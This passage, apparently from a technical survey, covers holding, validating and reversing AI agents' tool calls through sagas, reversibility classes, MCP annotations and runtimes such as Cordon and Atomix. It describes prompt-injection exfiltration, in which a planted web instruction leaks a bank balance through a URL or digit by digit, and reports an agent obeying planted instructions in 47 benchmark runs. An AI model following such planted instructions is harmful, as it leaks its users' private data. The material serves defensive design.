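The second condition is stricter than necessary. If the agent misread the date on the invoice and copied the wrong date into the payment's reference line, the money would still reach the supplier. An operator could ignore errors that don't change the effect, but then someone has to judge which errors those are.

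Long tasks make the third condition hard to meet. Suppose a payment depends on 20 events and each judgement has a 0.5% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. With 100 events it is about 39%. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 1% for 20 events, whether or not the mistakes are independent, each judgement must have at most a 0.05% chance of being mistaken.

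Chen and colleagues instead require an effect to fit the user's current intent, the authority the user has given the agent, and the system's policy before it is released. The payment could appear to pass this test, since the company wanted to pay this invoice, the agent was allowed to, and the amount was within its limit. They also show that a checker cannot reliably tell a valid history from an invalid one if the two look identical to it. Even a checker that reads the agent's whole history may have this problem when the invoice is wrong, because the history may not show whose account the number belongs to. The evidence then has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier invoice or a phone call to the supplier.

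### A wait of unknown length

In the classical case, the system waits some milliseconds for a write, until stable storage confirms that it is complete. No similar signal shows that a decision is wrong. If the company phones the supplier, the hold lasts until it gets an answer, and the remaining risk is whatever the call cannot reveal. If no available check can catch an error, the company can only wait for it to come to light some other way. The hold would then have to last at least as long as the detection latency, the time from the error to its discovery. Holding the payment can also delay that discovery if the supplier notices the mistake only when its money fails to arrive.

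This latency may have no upper limit, because some errors are never discovered. After a week with no reported problems, the company cannot tell whether the account number was right or nobody has noticed that it was wrong. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), the operator of one agent system analyses 22 silent failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The count necessarily excludes failures that nobody has discovered.

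## Which agent actions can be taken back?

If a company finds an error only after releasing an action, what it can still do depends on the action. If the purchasing agent makes a wrong ledger entry and the company deletes it before anyone has read it, the ledger is exactly as it was. This is *restoration*. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can send one payment back. This is *compensation* in Gray's sense, and the extra payment and the refund both stay on the bank statements. Some mistakes have no remedy. If the agent emails one supplier the prices that another supplier charges, the company can apologise and ask the supplier to delete the email, but the supplier now knows the prices.

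Definitions of reversibility can leave out whether anyone saw the result. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, summarises the definition from classical planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Deleting the email from the supplier's mailbox could meet that definition even if the supplier had already read it.

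### Sagas

Database researchers developed a theory of compensation because a transaction that runs for hours holds parts of the database that shorter transactions must wait for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the steps already done.

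The company's purchase could run as a saga:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Enter the purchase in the ledger | Enter a reversal |
| Pay the supplier | Ask for the money back |
| Email the confirmation | Email a correction |

If the payment fails, the saga reverses the ledger entry. If the email fails, the company should send it again rather than ask for the money back. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, guidance for software that spans several services, puts compensable steps, which can be undone, first. Next comes the *pivot transaction*, the point of no return, which here is the payment. The remaining steps are ones the system can safely repeat until they succeed.

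Each step of a saga commits separately, so others can act on its result before the saga ends. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) examines how compensation affects those who have done so. In one example, a flight has 100 seats, customers have reserved 95, and the airline has so far refused 10 requests.

1. One customer reserves five seats, which fills the flight.
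2. Another customer asks for three seats. The system refuses, and the count of refusals rises to 11.
3. The first customer's reservation turns out to be a mistake, and a compensating transaction cancels it.

The flight again has 95 reserved seats, but the count of refusals stays at 11 and the second customer has no seats. Without the mistaken reservation, there would have been 98 reserved seats and 10 refusals. Korth and colleagues call a compensation *sound* if it leaves no such trace. Let *S* be the starting state, *X* the history that includes the mistaken transaction, its compensation and the transactions that depended on it, and *Y* some history of the dependent transactions alone. The compensation is sound if

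X(*S*) = Y(*S*)

Soundness is guaranteed if the compensating operations and the dependent ones give the same result in either order. If the flight had had room for both customers, the cancellation would have been sound, because the system can subtract five seats and add three in either order. On the full flight, the refusal depended on the mistaken reservation, and cancelling that reservation later does not reverse the refusal. Korth and colleagues still consider the outcome acceptable, and they let each application define how much of the aftermath to clean up. For instance, a shop that takes back goods has to decide whether to cancel the order it placed to replace them.

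They also wanted to undo transactions committed "erroneously", where the system worked correctly but somebody later finds a reason to regret the decision. The payment to the wrong account is an example. An ordinary saga would not undo it, because no step failed. The company can still start the compensation on request, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* allows for completed operations, but only if it has kept the records of how to undo each step. In the purchasing example, it needs those records on Thursday, long after the agent has finished.

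Even then, the compensation may fail. Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to complete once it has begun, and a database can enforce this by resuming it after a crash, but the company cannot make a stranger return 50,000 dollars. Their paper leaves out what Gray called real actions, such as dispensing money, and these matter most here. Microsoft notes that compensation can fail and may need a person to sort things out. It advises making each compensating step safe to repeat and placing irreversible steps after all critical checks.

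### Emails, payments, deployments and posts

The company can cancel any action while holding it. After release, its options depend on who controls the place where the action took effect.

Gmail's "undo send" feature briefly holds a message before sending it. Users can choose a hold of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns staff and students that they cannot otherwise recall a message.

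Outlook can delete a message that has already arrived if the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the service keeps trying for up to 24 hours and by default deletes even messages that the recipient has read, but not copies that the recipient has forwarded by hand. Microsoft at first ruled out recalling mail sent to other organisations, for privacy and legal reasons. Since 2026, an organisation can accept recalls from outside senders that it has put on a list, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). The feature is off by default and works only between Microsoft 365 customers. The purchasing company could therefore recall an email to its supplier only if both used Microsoft 365 and the supplier had already put the company on its list.

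A correction may be enough to make up for a mistaken email, depending on what the email said. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical programs, counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the sender can follow it with a cancellation. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) class emails as irreversible in *Atomix*, a runtime for agents' tool calls. A cancellation helps if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting and nobody has set out yet, but it is useless if the email disclosed another supplier's prices.

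A merchant usually takes a card payment in two stages. It first places a hold, which reduces what the customer can spend but moves no money, and then captures the charge, which moves the money. Releasing the hold nearly restores the original state, although the customer may have needed the money in the meantime. After capture, the merchant can only make a refund, which is a second payment back to the customer and may not cover all the fees. An agent working for the merchant can release a hold or make a refund itself, but one working for the customer has to ask the merchant or dispute the charge through the customer's bank.

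An instant transfer skips these stages and reaches the payee within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the payee usually has to agree. *Task-State Governance* classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, which fits an instant transfer to a stranger better than a card payment to an established shop. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt while they work, calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much, so a company might write off a lost 40 dollars but try to recover 50,000.

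If an agent installs a faulty program on the company's own servers, the company can usually put the previous version back. That doesn't reverse what the faulty program did in the meantime, such as charging customers the wrong price. Publishing a software package is harder to take back, because each installation is a copy on somebody else's computer. The publisher can withdraw the faulty version, which prevents most new installations, and release a fixed one, but users have to install the fix. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and argues for describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command.

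Deleting a public post takes it off the site, but readers remember it and may have copied it. Unlike someone who sends an email, someone who publishes a post usually doesn't know whom to send a correction to.

| Action and stage | Best remedy | Who has to act | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, during the undo period | Cancel it | Sender | Nothing |
| Email, delivered in the same organisation | Recall it | Sender | Whatever the recipient read or forwarded by hand |
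| Email, delivered elsewhere | Send a correction | Sender | The original email, unless the receiving organisation accepts recalls |
| Card hold | Release it | Merchant | Nothing, once the bank frees the money |
| Captured card charge | Refund it | Merchant | Two payments, and perhaps a fee |
| Instant transfer | Ask for the money back | Banks and payee | The whole loss, if the payee refuses |
| Program on the company's own servers | Put the previous version back | Company | Whatever the faulty version did |
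| Published package | Withdraw it and publish a fix | Publisher, then every user | Installed copies |
| Public post | Delete it and publish a correction | Author | What people read or copied |

### A five-level scale for tools

Before an agent acts, its operator needs to know which of these cases applies. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale called Reversibility Classes that software can apply to each tool call. Waghmare and Sufi work at Two Much Labs, the company that publishes the scale, so their evaluation is not independent.

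| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
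| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | None, as with disclosed information or data destroyed for good | Never act without explicit permission |

Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the complete prior state.
2. Whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back without another person's help.
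3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The ledger entry can meet all of these, but the payment to the stranger cannot, because getting the money back depends on other people. That would make the payment at least R3. The scale puts every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, so an email with the wrong meeting time gets the same class as one that gives away prices. But if editing a shared file sends somebody a notification as a side effect, the scale rates only the edit. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

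A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a tool that the software does not recognise gets R4. An operator can lower the class of some calls to R1 by having the system save the prior state first, but cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The class doesn't measure harm, so a compensable action can still do serious damage before the compensation arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools with an effect are in R4, and only 49 are in R1 or R2. These numbers count each tool once, though agents may use some tools far more than others.

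MCP already lets a tool's developer attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data, can destroy things or reaches outside systems. To see whether these hints could replace the scale, Waghmare and Sufi translated them into its classes. Tools with a read-only hint became R0, and other tools that reach outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if they can destroy things and R1 if they cannot. No combination gives R2, because no hint covers compensation.

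Comparable hints were available for 481 tools. The hints and the draft classes agreed on 363 of these. Of the other 118, the hints gave 85 a higher class and 33 a lower one. If software asks for approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the draft classes would add approval requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20, including ten that have a read-only hint but a draft class of R4. The comparison cannot show which method is right, because the draft classes are themselves unverified judgements.

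The only human review suggests that many of the draft classes are too low. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved up and six moved down. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools in R1 and left only one there, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The reasons included different assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the new ratings are not reliable either, but they make exact restoration look very rare among these tools.

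### When an undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works as expected. They saved a copy of a text file and had a program edit the file in place of an agent. In some cases a second edit followed, as if by a colleague. They then tried three ways of undoing the first edit:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge |
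|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. In a fourth scenario, the system could not save a copy before the edit, so it raised the edit to R4 and withheld it.

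Restoring the saved copy made the file match the original every time, so a test that checked only for a match would have passed despite the lost work. The risk grows the longer the agent's mistake goes unnoticed, because colleagues have more time to build on the file.

The same thing happened with other tools. In Git, which tracks versions of code, a common way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the project back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In both cases, a check for later changes prevented the loss by postponing the undo.

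Even with no colleague involved, Git's undo was sometimes incomplete. When the agent's commit completed a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had put this tool in R1. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain input field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

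These tests used small, invented examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. None included a colleague making a change at the same moment as an undo, or an outsider watching. The tests show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur.

### A replay of recorded attacks

In a separate experiment, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where their software would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent worked with contained instructions planted to simulate an attack. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of the 47 to a particular action.

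For this test, the software also used a *session guard*. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises its later calls to R4 if they could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. With the guard, the software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that treats writes as risky and reads as safe would have asked before 18 of them.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether their approach would reduce the number of requests, and it did not. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have made 1,904 requests with the guard and 1,895 with the simpler rule. The agent succeeded in 770 of these runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request. Saving copies of private files so that changes to them could be undone removed just one request from the runs without an attack.

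No one approved or refused requests during the replay, which always continues to the next recorded call. It therefore cannot measure how many attacks people would have stopped or how many legitimate tasks they would have disrupted.

The guard caught 11 more actions than the simpler rule because it treated a web page request as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler rule. The improvement therefore came from tracking where data could go, and the distinction between restorable and compensable actions contributed nothing.

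## Do read-only tool calls leave effects outside?

Waghmare and Sufi put most of the tools they rated in R0 (no effect), and their scale would let agents call these without asking. That suits an agent opening a file on its own computer, but to read anything on another firm's server, the agent has to send a request. In recovery theory, such a request is an output, like an email or a payment. Nobody can recall it, and it may trigger an action on the server.

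### What a read-only label permits

Software gives agents more freedom with tools labeled read-only. For example, a client, the program that sends the agent's calls, might skip the confirmation dialog, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Programs also repeat reads freely. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) proposes a new web request for lookups, which software can restart automatically without the risk of half-finished changes. Some systems run reads before the agent asks for them, to save time. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a course for tool developers, describes a read-only tool as "safe to call speculatively".

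A read with a hidden effect can therefore run without approval, several times, or for a step the agent never takes.

In MCP, developers apply the label through a hint. The schema of the Model Context Protocol has four such hints about a tool's behaviour, each with a default for tools whose developers leave it out:

| Hint | Wording | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | "If true, the tool does not modify its environment." | False |
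| `destructiveHint` | "If true, the tool may perform destructive updates to its environment"; if false, it "performs only additive updates" | True |
| `idempotentHint` | If true, repeating a call with identical arguments has "no additional effect on its environment" | False |
| `openWorldHint` | "If true, this tool may interact with an 'open world' of external entities"; if false, its "domain of interaction is closed" | True |

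The destructive and idempotent hints apply only when the read-only hint is false. The schema also warns that hints may not describe a tool accurately: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." A server, the program that offers the tools, can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to the blog post, most clients in practice trust any server the user has chosen to install.

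Even an accurate read-only hint doesn't cover disclosure. A web search tool may modify nothing, but the firm that runs the search engine still receives every query. The open-world hint is the only one that concerns outside parties, and the post mostly recommends using it to decide how carefully to treat a tool's results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page.

### The limit in the HTTP standard

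The web has had a similar label for much longer. Each request in HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, names a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard (RFC 9110), defines some methods as *safe*, including GET but not POST. According to Infusionsoft's developer guide *HTTP Methods*, which restates the definition, safe methods are essentially read-only, and the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server.

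The definition covers only what the client requests. A server can still log a GET request or keep statistics, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers. The server could also delete a record, and the client cannot prevent that.

MCP's hint has a different limit, because it covers any change the tool makes to its environment, requested or not. Neither definition is quite enough for output commit, which depends on whether an outsider would still know something, or something outside would still be changed, after a rollback.

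### How a lookup can change something

Suppose the purchasing agent visits a website to compare prices, and an attacker has planted an instruction on the page to look up a discount at another address, with the company's bank balance added to the end. A web address can carry almost any text, so the agent's ordinary GET request sends the balance to the server. The attacker can read it in the server's log, even if the agent gets back only an error page. Blocking the reply would not help, because the server receives the address before it replies.

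Other addresses trigger an action. An email may contain a link that confirms an order or cancels a subscription as soon as somebody opens it, so an agent that opens the link to find out what it is for also triggers the action. This happened on a larger scale in May 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. Some web applications, including the note-keeping service Backpack, had put their delete commands behind ordinary links. The accelerator fetched those links too, with the user's login, and Backpack users found pages missing. Confirmation boxes did not help, because the accelerator requested the addresses without displaying the boxes.

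The IETF, which publishes internet standards, had covered this case in the version of HTTP then in force. It acknowledged that nobody can ensure a GET request has no side effects, and reasoned that users are not accountable for side effects they did not request. This settled who was to blame but did not restore the lost pages.

Reading mail can change the mailbox. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail on a server, by default marks a message as read when a program fetches its text, though a program can also fetch the text without setting the mark. Suppose the agent opens the supplier's message asking for payment on Thursday. An employee who looks only at unread mail may then miss it, and the wrong payment stays undiscovered for longer. The company can mark the message as unread once it notices, but it cannot take back a read receipt that the mail program has sent to the supplier.

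A database lookup usually begins with SELECT, but in Postgres and many other databases a SELECT can call a stored function that inserts or deletes rows. A query that lists overdue invoices might call a function that also records a reminder as sent. A tool that accepts any query beginning with SELECT would run it. Running the query in a read-only transaction is a better safeguard, because Postgres then refuses the write.

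A lookup may also leave a file behind. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), an earlier draft of the proposal by Reschke and colleagues, calls QUERY requests safe because they don't change the queried resource, but it allows the server to create other web resources while processing them. If a company's reporting service did this, a search for unpaid salaries could leave a saved report at a new address, and the company would have to control who can open it.

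Finally, lookups can use up money and request allowances. The query tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* requires the caller to name a project for "query execution and billing", so a query can cost money even if it changes no tables. Many services also limit how many requests a customer may make in an hour. If the purchasing agent shares an allowance with the company's payroll program, its retries can use up the allowance and delay payroll. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint does not recover the money or the allowance.

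### How recent systems draw the line

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, separates reads by where they go. His software checks an agent's calls against a plan that a language model draws up from the user's request before the agent has read anything. Checking every lookup caused many false alarms, so he sorted the 69 tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, by reading their descriptions:

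- 44 are local reads, which look at the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or banking data;
- one is an external read, the tool that fetches a web page, because its address can carry data out;
- 24 write something or act on the outside.

Only local reads skip the check. Shavit argues that a read prompted by an attacker does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the software still checks writes and sends. That check would catch the request carrying the bank balance if the plan did not include fetching web pages. Shavit found that security suffered when web requests also skipped the check.

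But his argument is about attacks, and some hidden effects need no attacker. A mail tool that marks the supplier's complaint as read causes harm even if no write follows. The sorting of tools also relies on their descriptions, so it misses any effect that a description omits. The proportions are specific to this benchmark. Only one of its 45 reading tools accesses the open web, whereas an agent that does research online may send most of its reads there.

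Speculative execution depends even more heavily on the read-only label. In *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model guesses the agent's next step, and the system starts on that step before the agent has chosen it. It starts an action early only if the action's type is on a fixed list of read-only types, which the researchers derive from each benchmark's tools. Their examples of safe actions are API queries, page navigations and database reads. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the result and the agent carries on as if nothing had happened.

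Wrong guesses are common. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the best version matched the agent's actual read-only action 23.7% of the time. Li and colleagues call the method lossless, and the agent does take the same steps it would have taken without the guesses, but the server still receives the discarded requests. If a wrong guess opens a link that cancels an order, the order is cancelled even though the agent never chose to open that link. Treating page navigation as safe repeats the assumption behind Web Accelerator. The tests replayed recorded agent runs, so they do not show how often such requests would do harm on live websites.

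*AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead runs guessed actions in an isolated copy of the agent's computer. It keeps the copy if the agent then requests the same action from the same state, and otherwise discards it. It can therefore run guessed commands that change files, which a read-only list would forbid. It excludes effects that it cannot isolate, and its implementation covers only the file system. Somebody still has to identify the commands that reach a network, because the copy does not include the server at the other end.

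Kovalenko and Redchych take a third approach, which is to have every tool declare its effect. In Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, a simulated office and a simulated online shop have tools in four classes:

- *pure* tools compute an answer from their inputs;
- *read* tools look at stored data;
- *write* tools make changes that someone can correct later;
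- *destructive* tools delete data, reach other people or move money.

Each tool also declares whether repeating it is harmless and which records it reads and writes. Sending an email counts as destructive because people have read it. Under MCP's wording, however, a developer could call it additive, since the mailbox only gains a message. With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and detect problems such as a deletion the user never confirmed. One untrained model with about 4 billion parameters made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one set of tests.

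Kovalenko and Redchych then tested whether models use the declarations. A model trained on the office tools without the declarations learned to ask for confirmation based on particular tool names, and it lost much of this habit on the shop's unfamiliar tools. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little. The models were small, and larger ones may do better, but the result favours having software enforce the declarations over trusting the model to respect them.

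Enforcement would still miss the bank balance, because a web lookup changes no records and would count as a read. The list of records it touches would not show what its address contains. A label for a whole tool is the same whether a request fetches a public price list or carries a secret. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing whether the four hints are adequate, and its charter lists annotations that software sets at runtime as one option.

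### When to hold a read

Holding a read interrupts the agent more than holding a payment does. The agent can leave a payment waiting and start on the next invoice, but it can't use a page it hasn't received. Where possible, the company should remove the effect and let the read run:

| Read | What may change or get out | How the company could handle it |
|---|---|---|
| File on the agent's own computer | Nothing | Run it |
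| Mail | The unread mark, or a receipt | Fetch without setting the mark, and turn receipts off |
| Database query | Whatever a stored function writes | Run it in a read-only transaction |
| Paid or rationed lookup | Money, or a shared allowance | Estimate the cost first, and hold the query if it exceeds a budget |
| Web page on an approved site | A record of the visit | Run it |
| Any other web page | Data in the address, or an action behind the link | Hold it for a check, and never run it ahead of need |

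Google's query tool already supports the estimate. It has a "dry run" option that returns statistics about a query without running it.

The last row could cover many requests. The MCP blog post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside, which lets an attacker steal data through an agent. It also quotes a reader's proposal that, once an agent has seen untrusted content, software should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. The session guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested follows similar reasoning, but private data triggers it. The purchasing agent reads both the company's ledger and invoices from strangers, so either rule would apply within minutes, and every request to an unapproved site would then have to wait.

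Checking the text of each address is not enough to make those requests safe. An attacker could publish ten pages numbered 0 to 9 and instruct the agent to open the page that matches the first digit of the balance, then the page that matches the second, and so on. Five requests would reveal a five-digit balance, and each address would look harmless. To protect the balance, the company has to limit the agent to a list of approved sites and exclude any site where a stranger can see who visits which page.

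## How do agent runtimes hold actions back until they are checked?

An agent's model only writes requests. The *runtime* is the software that carries them out, so a company that wants to stop a payment has to stop it there. A runtime could pay the 50,000 dollars as soon as the request arrives, or hold the request and pay after somebody has checked it. An influential early proposal was to act immediately and rely on undoing mistakes.

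### Acting first

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. Their runtime therefore carries out the agent's request, shows the user what happened and offers to reverse it. They grant that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

How GoEX reverses an action depends on where the action took effect:

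- For a call to a web service, it looks in a table for the opposite call. If there is none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the calls in it.
- For files, it saves versions with Git.
- For a database, it can make the change immediately and have a language model write the reversal, or it can keep the database transaction open until the user accepts the result.

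Keeping a database transaction open is already a way to hold an action back. It guarantees that the action can be reversed exactly, but other users may have to wait.

When an action cannot be undone, GoEX tries to limit the damage. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent credentials for that service only, so an agent asked to send a Slack message cannot reach the user's bank. This would not prevent the error in the paper's running example, where an assistant emails sensitive information to the wrong person, because the user did ask for an email. Patil and colleagues also suggest letting an agent read mail but not send it, which would prevent the error but also keep the agent from sending the email the user wanted.

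The paper describes a design but does not measure how often its undo works. Under this design, the purchasing agent would pay on Monday and the company would have to judge the result, but the wrong payment looked the same as a right one until Thursday.

### Holding a whole task

Chen and colleagues' runtime, Cordon, holds an agent's actions until it has checked them together. It treats everything the agent does for one task as a *semantic transaction*, which takes effect as a whole or not at all.

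Their example is an agent that has to diagnose an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for software), summarises them, writes a note for its colleagues and prepares a Slack message. Each call is reasonable by itself, but the summary could carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task in six steps:

1. **Interception.** Cordon sits where the runtime passes on tool calls. By then a call names its tool, arguments and destination, but nothing has happened yet.
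2. **Shadow state.** The note goes into a separate view of the files. The agent's later reads use this view, so the agent sees its own note while the real files stay as they were.
3. **Outbox.** The Slack message goes into a list of pending external actions. Each entry records the destination, the content, the agent's authority to send it and an idempotency key, by which a receiver can recognise a repeat.
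4. **Lineage graph.** Cordon gives each result an identifier and records which results fed into later ones. Here the log leads to the summary and the summary to the message, even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.
5. **Validation.** Cordon checks the whole task against a set of rules. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another forbids sensitive changes that rest on untrusted input. If an action needs a person's approval, that approval covers only this action, this destination and a limited time.
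6. **Commit or abort.** A commit moves the staged files into the real workspace and releases the approved outbox entries. An abort discards the staged files and cancels the entries.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit of transaction *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C<sub>t</sub>*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

where *C<sub>t</sub>* stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at that moment, *E* for the external actions, and *W* and *D* for the agent's writes and deletions. In words, the task must pass the check, no external action may have left yet, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the local changes.

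Cordon itself can crash between these steps, so it logs its progress and, before a commit, writes a list of everything it is about to do. What it does after a restart depends on how far it had got:

| Progress at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| It has prepared the task but run nothing | Aborts |
| It has run some of the commands | Asks a person to review, because it cannot tell how far they got |
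| It was validating | Returns to validation |
| It has written the commit list | Finishes the commit if the staged files still match the list, and otherwise rolls back |
| It has sent an external action | Does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they wrote, each with a hidden risk such as a leaked secret, a change to a sensitive file or a mass deletion. Without protection, the agent took the risky action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 actions, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards.

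The gap comes partly from how the test was designed. The 45 workflows combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so the 14 is a total for nine defences used separately, and a company that combined several of them might do better. The same people also wrote the workflows, the adapters and Cordon's rules. Blocking every action would also have stopped all 45, but Cordon still let the agent do ordinary tasks. On subsets of two public benchmarks of such tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one, 100% with and without it on the other).

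Excluding approval waits, the risky workflows finished 24.6–27.9% faster with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues explain that Cordon cut unsafe runs short, which saved model calls. This saving would not carry over to ordinary tasks, for which they report no timings. Cordon's own processing took 22–23% of the running time. With approval waits included, the workflows took 22.7% longer when a person approved every request and 7.5% less time when the person rejected the risky ones.

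Staging also made local recovery more complete. After a deliberately bad step, Cordon's rollback took about 4 ms, left no stray changes, and let the task continue in all 15 trials. Two common Git commands each left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files it does not track, and the task could not continue in any trial.

### The outbox pattern

Cordon's outbox has a precedent in ordinary business software, the *transactional outbox*. Suppose a program enters a purchase in the ledger and then emails the supplier. If it crashes before sending the email, the supplier never gets it. If it sends the email first and the ledger entry fails, the supplier gets a confirmation of a purchase the company never recorded. With an outbox, the program writes the ledger entry and the email to the same database in one transaction, so either both are saved or neither is. A separate program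 then reads the outbox, sends each email and marks it as sent.

This second program can also crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent. When it restarts, it sends the email again. An idempotency key prevents the duplicate if the receiver checks for keys, as some payment services do. According to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), an outbox and a receiver that recognises repeats handle staging and duplicates, but they do not guarantee that several different services each act exactly once.

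The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) can save an agent's progress and its intention to act in one database transaction. It cannot include the action itself, such as a command or a call to another service, in that transaction, so it tracks the action's state separately.

The ordinary outbox pattern protects only against crashes. It sends the email as soon as the ledger entry commits, even if the email is wrong. Agent runtimes also queue outgoing actions, but they add another condition for releasing them.

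### Waiting for earlier work

Holding every external action is impractical when the agent needs the answer to continue. An agent that books a trip can't choose a flight without knowing whether the airline still has seats. Atomix, the runtime from Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore holds some effects and lets others go. Every tool has an *adapter*, a small piece of code that states which resources a call touches and which class its effect belongs to:

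| Effect class | Example | When the tool runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | At commit | Atomix discards the email |

In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The reservations run immediately and return the providers' real confirmations. The email waits at its adapter, and the agent gets a reply that the email is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. The hotel has already seen the booking and may charge a fee.

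An optional class covers services that recognise repeated requests, such as some payment services. Its effects run immediately and have no handler for cancelling them. The idempotency key prevents a second payment but not a first payment to the wrong account. An operator should put a large transfer in the irreversible class, where Mohammadi and colleagues also list transfers.

Before Atomix releases the email, the software that coordinates the agent's calls has to *seal* the transaction, which it does once every call has returned or stopped. A sealed transaction can take no new reads or effects, and Atomix aborts if something tries to add one.

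Atomix also makes sure that no earlier work on the same resources is still under way. It numbers all work in order, and each resource, such as a hotel reservation, has a counter called its *frontier*. The coordinating software may raise a frontier to *e* only after every transaction with a number below *e* that touches the resource has finished. A sealed transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) may commit only if

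frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change
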